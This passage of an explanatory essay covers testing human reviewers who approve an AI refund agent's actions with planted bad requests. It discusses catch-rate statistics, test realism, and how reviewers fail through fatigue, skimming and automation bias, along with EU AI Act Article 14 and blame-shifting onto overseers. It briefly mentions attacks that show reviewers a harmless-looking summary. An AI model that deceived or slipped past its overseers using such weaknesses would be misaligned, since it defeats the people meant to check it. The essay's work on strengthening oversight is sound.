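Even a perfect score on 60 tests rules out only miss rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives this limit approximately, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss.

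Most reviewers won't get a perfect score. If one catches 36 of 60 test requests, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 71%. These calculations assume that the tests are independent and as hard as real bad requests.

If one in 50 requests is a planted bad one, a reviewer who answers 50 requests a day needs 60 working days to produce 60 results. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison when the tests weren't too easy. For decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard, which took an average of 214 tests. The shop could pool its reviewers' results to judge its screen or staffing much sooner than it could fairly rank individual reviewers.

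Tests also take up places in the queue. If they add 3% to the load, the average wait rises from 6 minutes to about 7 at 40 requests an hour, and from 30 minutes to nearly two hours at 48 requests an hour.

### Realism and disclosure

If reviewers can recognise the tests, the measured catch rate will be too high. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. At the airport studied, an estimated 34% of such images had a visual flaw or showed an unlikely scenario. Screeners gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag.

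A test refund can also have flaws that reveal it as a test, such as a customer with no earlier purchases or an order number out of sequence. The shop could copy a real complaint, replace the personal details and change the one fact that makes the refund wrong. The linked order and payment records have to match, or careful reviewers will notice the mismatch instead of the planted error. Some tests should also imitate attacks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite Google DeepMind researchers who expect attacks that show reviewers a harmless-looking summary.

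The people who write the tests shouldn't be responsible for the results. In 2015, the US Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that its local staff had carried out at 40 airports. Grover (2016) told the US Senate in *Aviation Security* that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests at most of these airports. Good Morning America reported that US screeners failed 95% of the time in an earlier round of undercover tests by another team. The European screeners in Buser and colleagues' study failed 21% of the time. Both the airports and the tests differed, so a catch rate means little without a description of how testers measured it.

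Reviewers should know that tests occur and how the company uses the results, but not which requests are tests. The European screeners knew about theirs. If the tests were secret, reviewers would lose the benefit of expecting bad requests, and those who found out might stop trusting the company. With disclosure, however, the measured catch rate applies only to reviewers who expect tests, so the company can't test for a month, stop, and assume the rate will stay the same.

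Planting bad requests also raises their share of the queue, which may itself affect the catch rate. If one real request in 1,000 is bad and the shop plants 20 more, a reviewer who finds a bad request is almost certainly looking at a test. Reviewers may then treat a real fraud as an exercise. After each rejection, the software should show whether the request was real and send suspected frauds to someone who can investigate. If the test was an altered version of a real request, the reviewer must then answer the original. Airport screeners similarly check the bag again without the projected weapon.

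### Measures to read together

For each period, the shop should record the catch rate, the wrongful rejection rate, the decision time, the request's position in the reviewer's session, the number of unanswered requests, and reversals. A reversal is a decision that someone later had to undo, such as a refund that turned out to be fraudulent or a rejection that a customer successfully challenged.

A single measure can be misleading. For example, decision time could fall because the screen has improved or because reviewers have stopped reading. The combinations of measures below are more informative, though each has other possible explanations.

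| What the shop sees | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate and decision time both fall later in the session | Reviewers are skimming because they are tired | Shorter sessions and fewer requests |
| Catch rate is low even though decisions are slow | The screen leaves out the evidence, or reviewers lack the knowledge to use it | A better screen, or a specialist |
| Catch rate and wrongful rejections rise together | Reviewers have become more suspicious without telling good from bad any better | Clearer policy and evidence |
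| Decision time falls while unanswered requests rise | Reviewers are rushing to clear the queue | More reviewers or fewer agents |
| Catch rate is high, but people later reverse many approvals | The tests are easier than real bad requests, or of a different kind | New tests based on the reversals |
| Decision time falls while the catch rate and wrongful rejections hold steady | The screen has made requests easier to judge | Keep the change |

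The software should place tests at random points in a session. Otherwise the shop couldn't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of harder work late in the day. Anthropic's experiment is difficult to interpret for the same reason.

Missing data can also make the results look better than they are. Grover reports that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no projected-image results in the 2013 fiscal year. At the shop, a reviewer who lets difficult requests expire could have a perfect catch rate on the rest, so the results should include unanswered tests.

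### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

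The article names automation bias and requires that a system's design enable its overseers "to remain aware" that they may tend to rely on its output too much. Awareness alone may not help much, though, since the students in Vance and colleagues' experiment refused fewer risky apps over time despite knowing what to look for. The article doesn't prescribe a method. It sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require a person to approve each action, and its duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

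Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people support.

These rules apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides whether someone can get a loan. Refunds aren't among them, so the shop's agent probably falls outside Article 14. The article might cover an agent that chose which job applicants to interview or which customers could pay in instalments.

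The rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU laws, such as medical devices and lifts. In general, a system already on the market by the date for its category falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

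### Who takes the blame

Some scholars argue that oversight rules can protect organisations instead of the people their systems affect. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The rules can then make a faulty system look acceptable and shift responsibility from the agencies that adopted it to the employees who operate it.

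In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Attention centred on the pilots' errors, although automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they suddenly had to handle.

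An approval gate could easily do the same. Suppose the shop's reviewer has 72 seconds per request and a screen that omits the customer's message. If the reviewer approves a fraudulent refund, the shop's records will show who approved it, but not the conditions that made the mistake likely. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* suggests that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions.

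The AI Act partly answers this objection by placing its main duties on companies. The developer has to make effective oversight possible, and the organisation using the system has to choose and train the overseers. But an employer that has met its legal duties on paper could still discipline a reviewer for missing something most people would have missed.

Another reply is that removing reviewers would also remove the protection they provide. In two of the studies with planted bad requests, people stopped about half of the bad actions. A reviewer who can stop the system also gives the people it affects someone to appeal to. Green's proposal doesn't require removing reviewers. It would require agencies to show that a system is appropriate and that the planned oversight works before they adopt it, and then to open their case to public review.

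Planted tests can provide some of that evidence. If they show that reviewers catch only 14% of bad refunds, the shop has no good reason to treat approval as its main safeguard or to blame an employee who misses one. It should lower the payment cap, block more refunds or change the reviewers' working conditions. The shop can fairly hold a reviewer responsible for ignoring a clear warning or approving requests without opening them, as long as the reviewer had time to read and could refuse without penalty. The shop should save the screen the reviewer saw and the queue length with every decision, so that it can tell these cases apart later.
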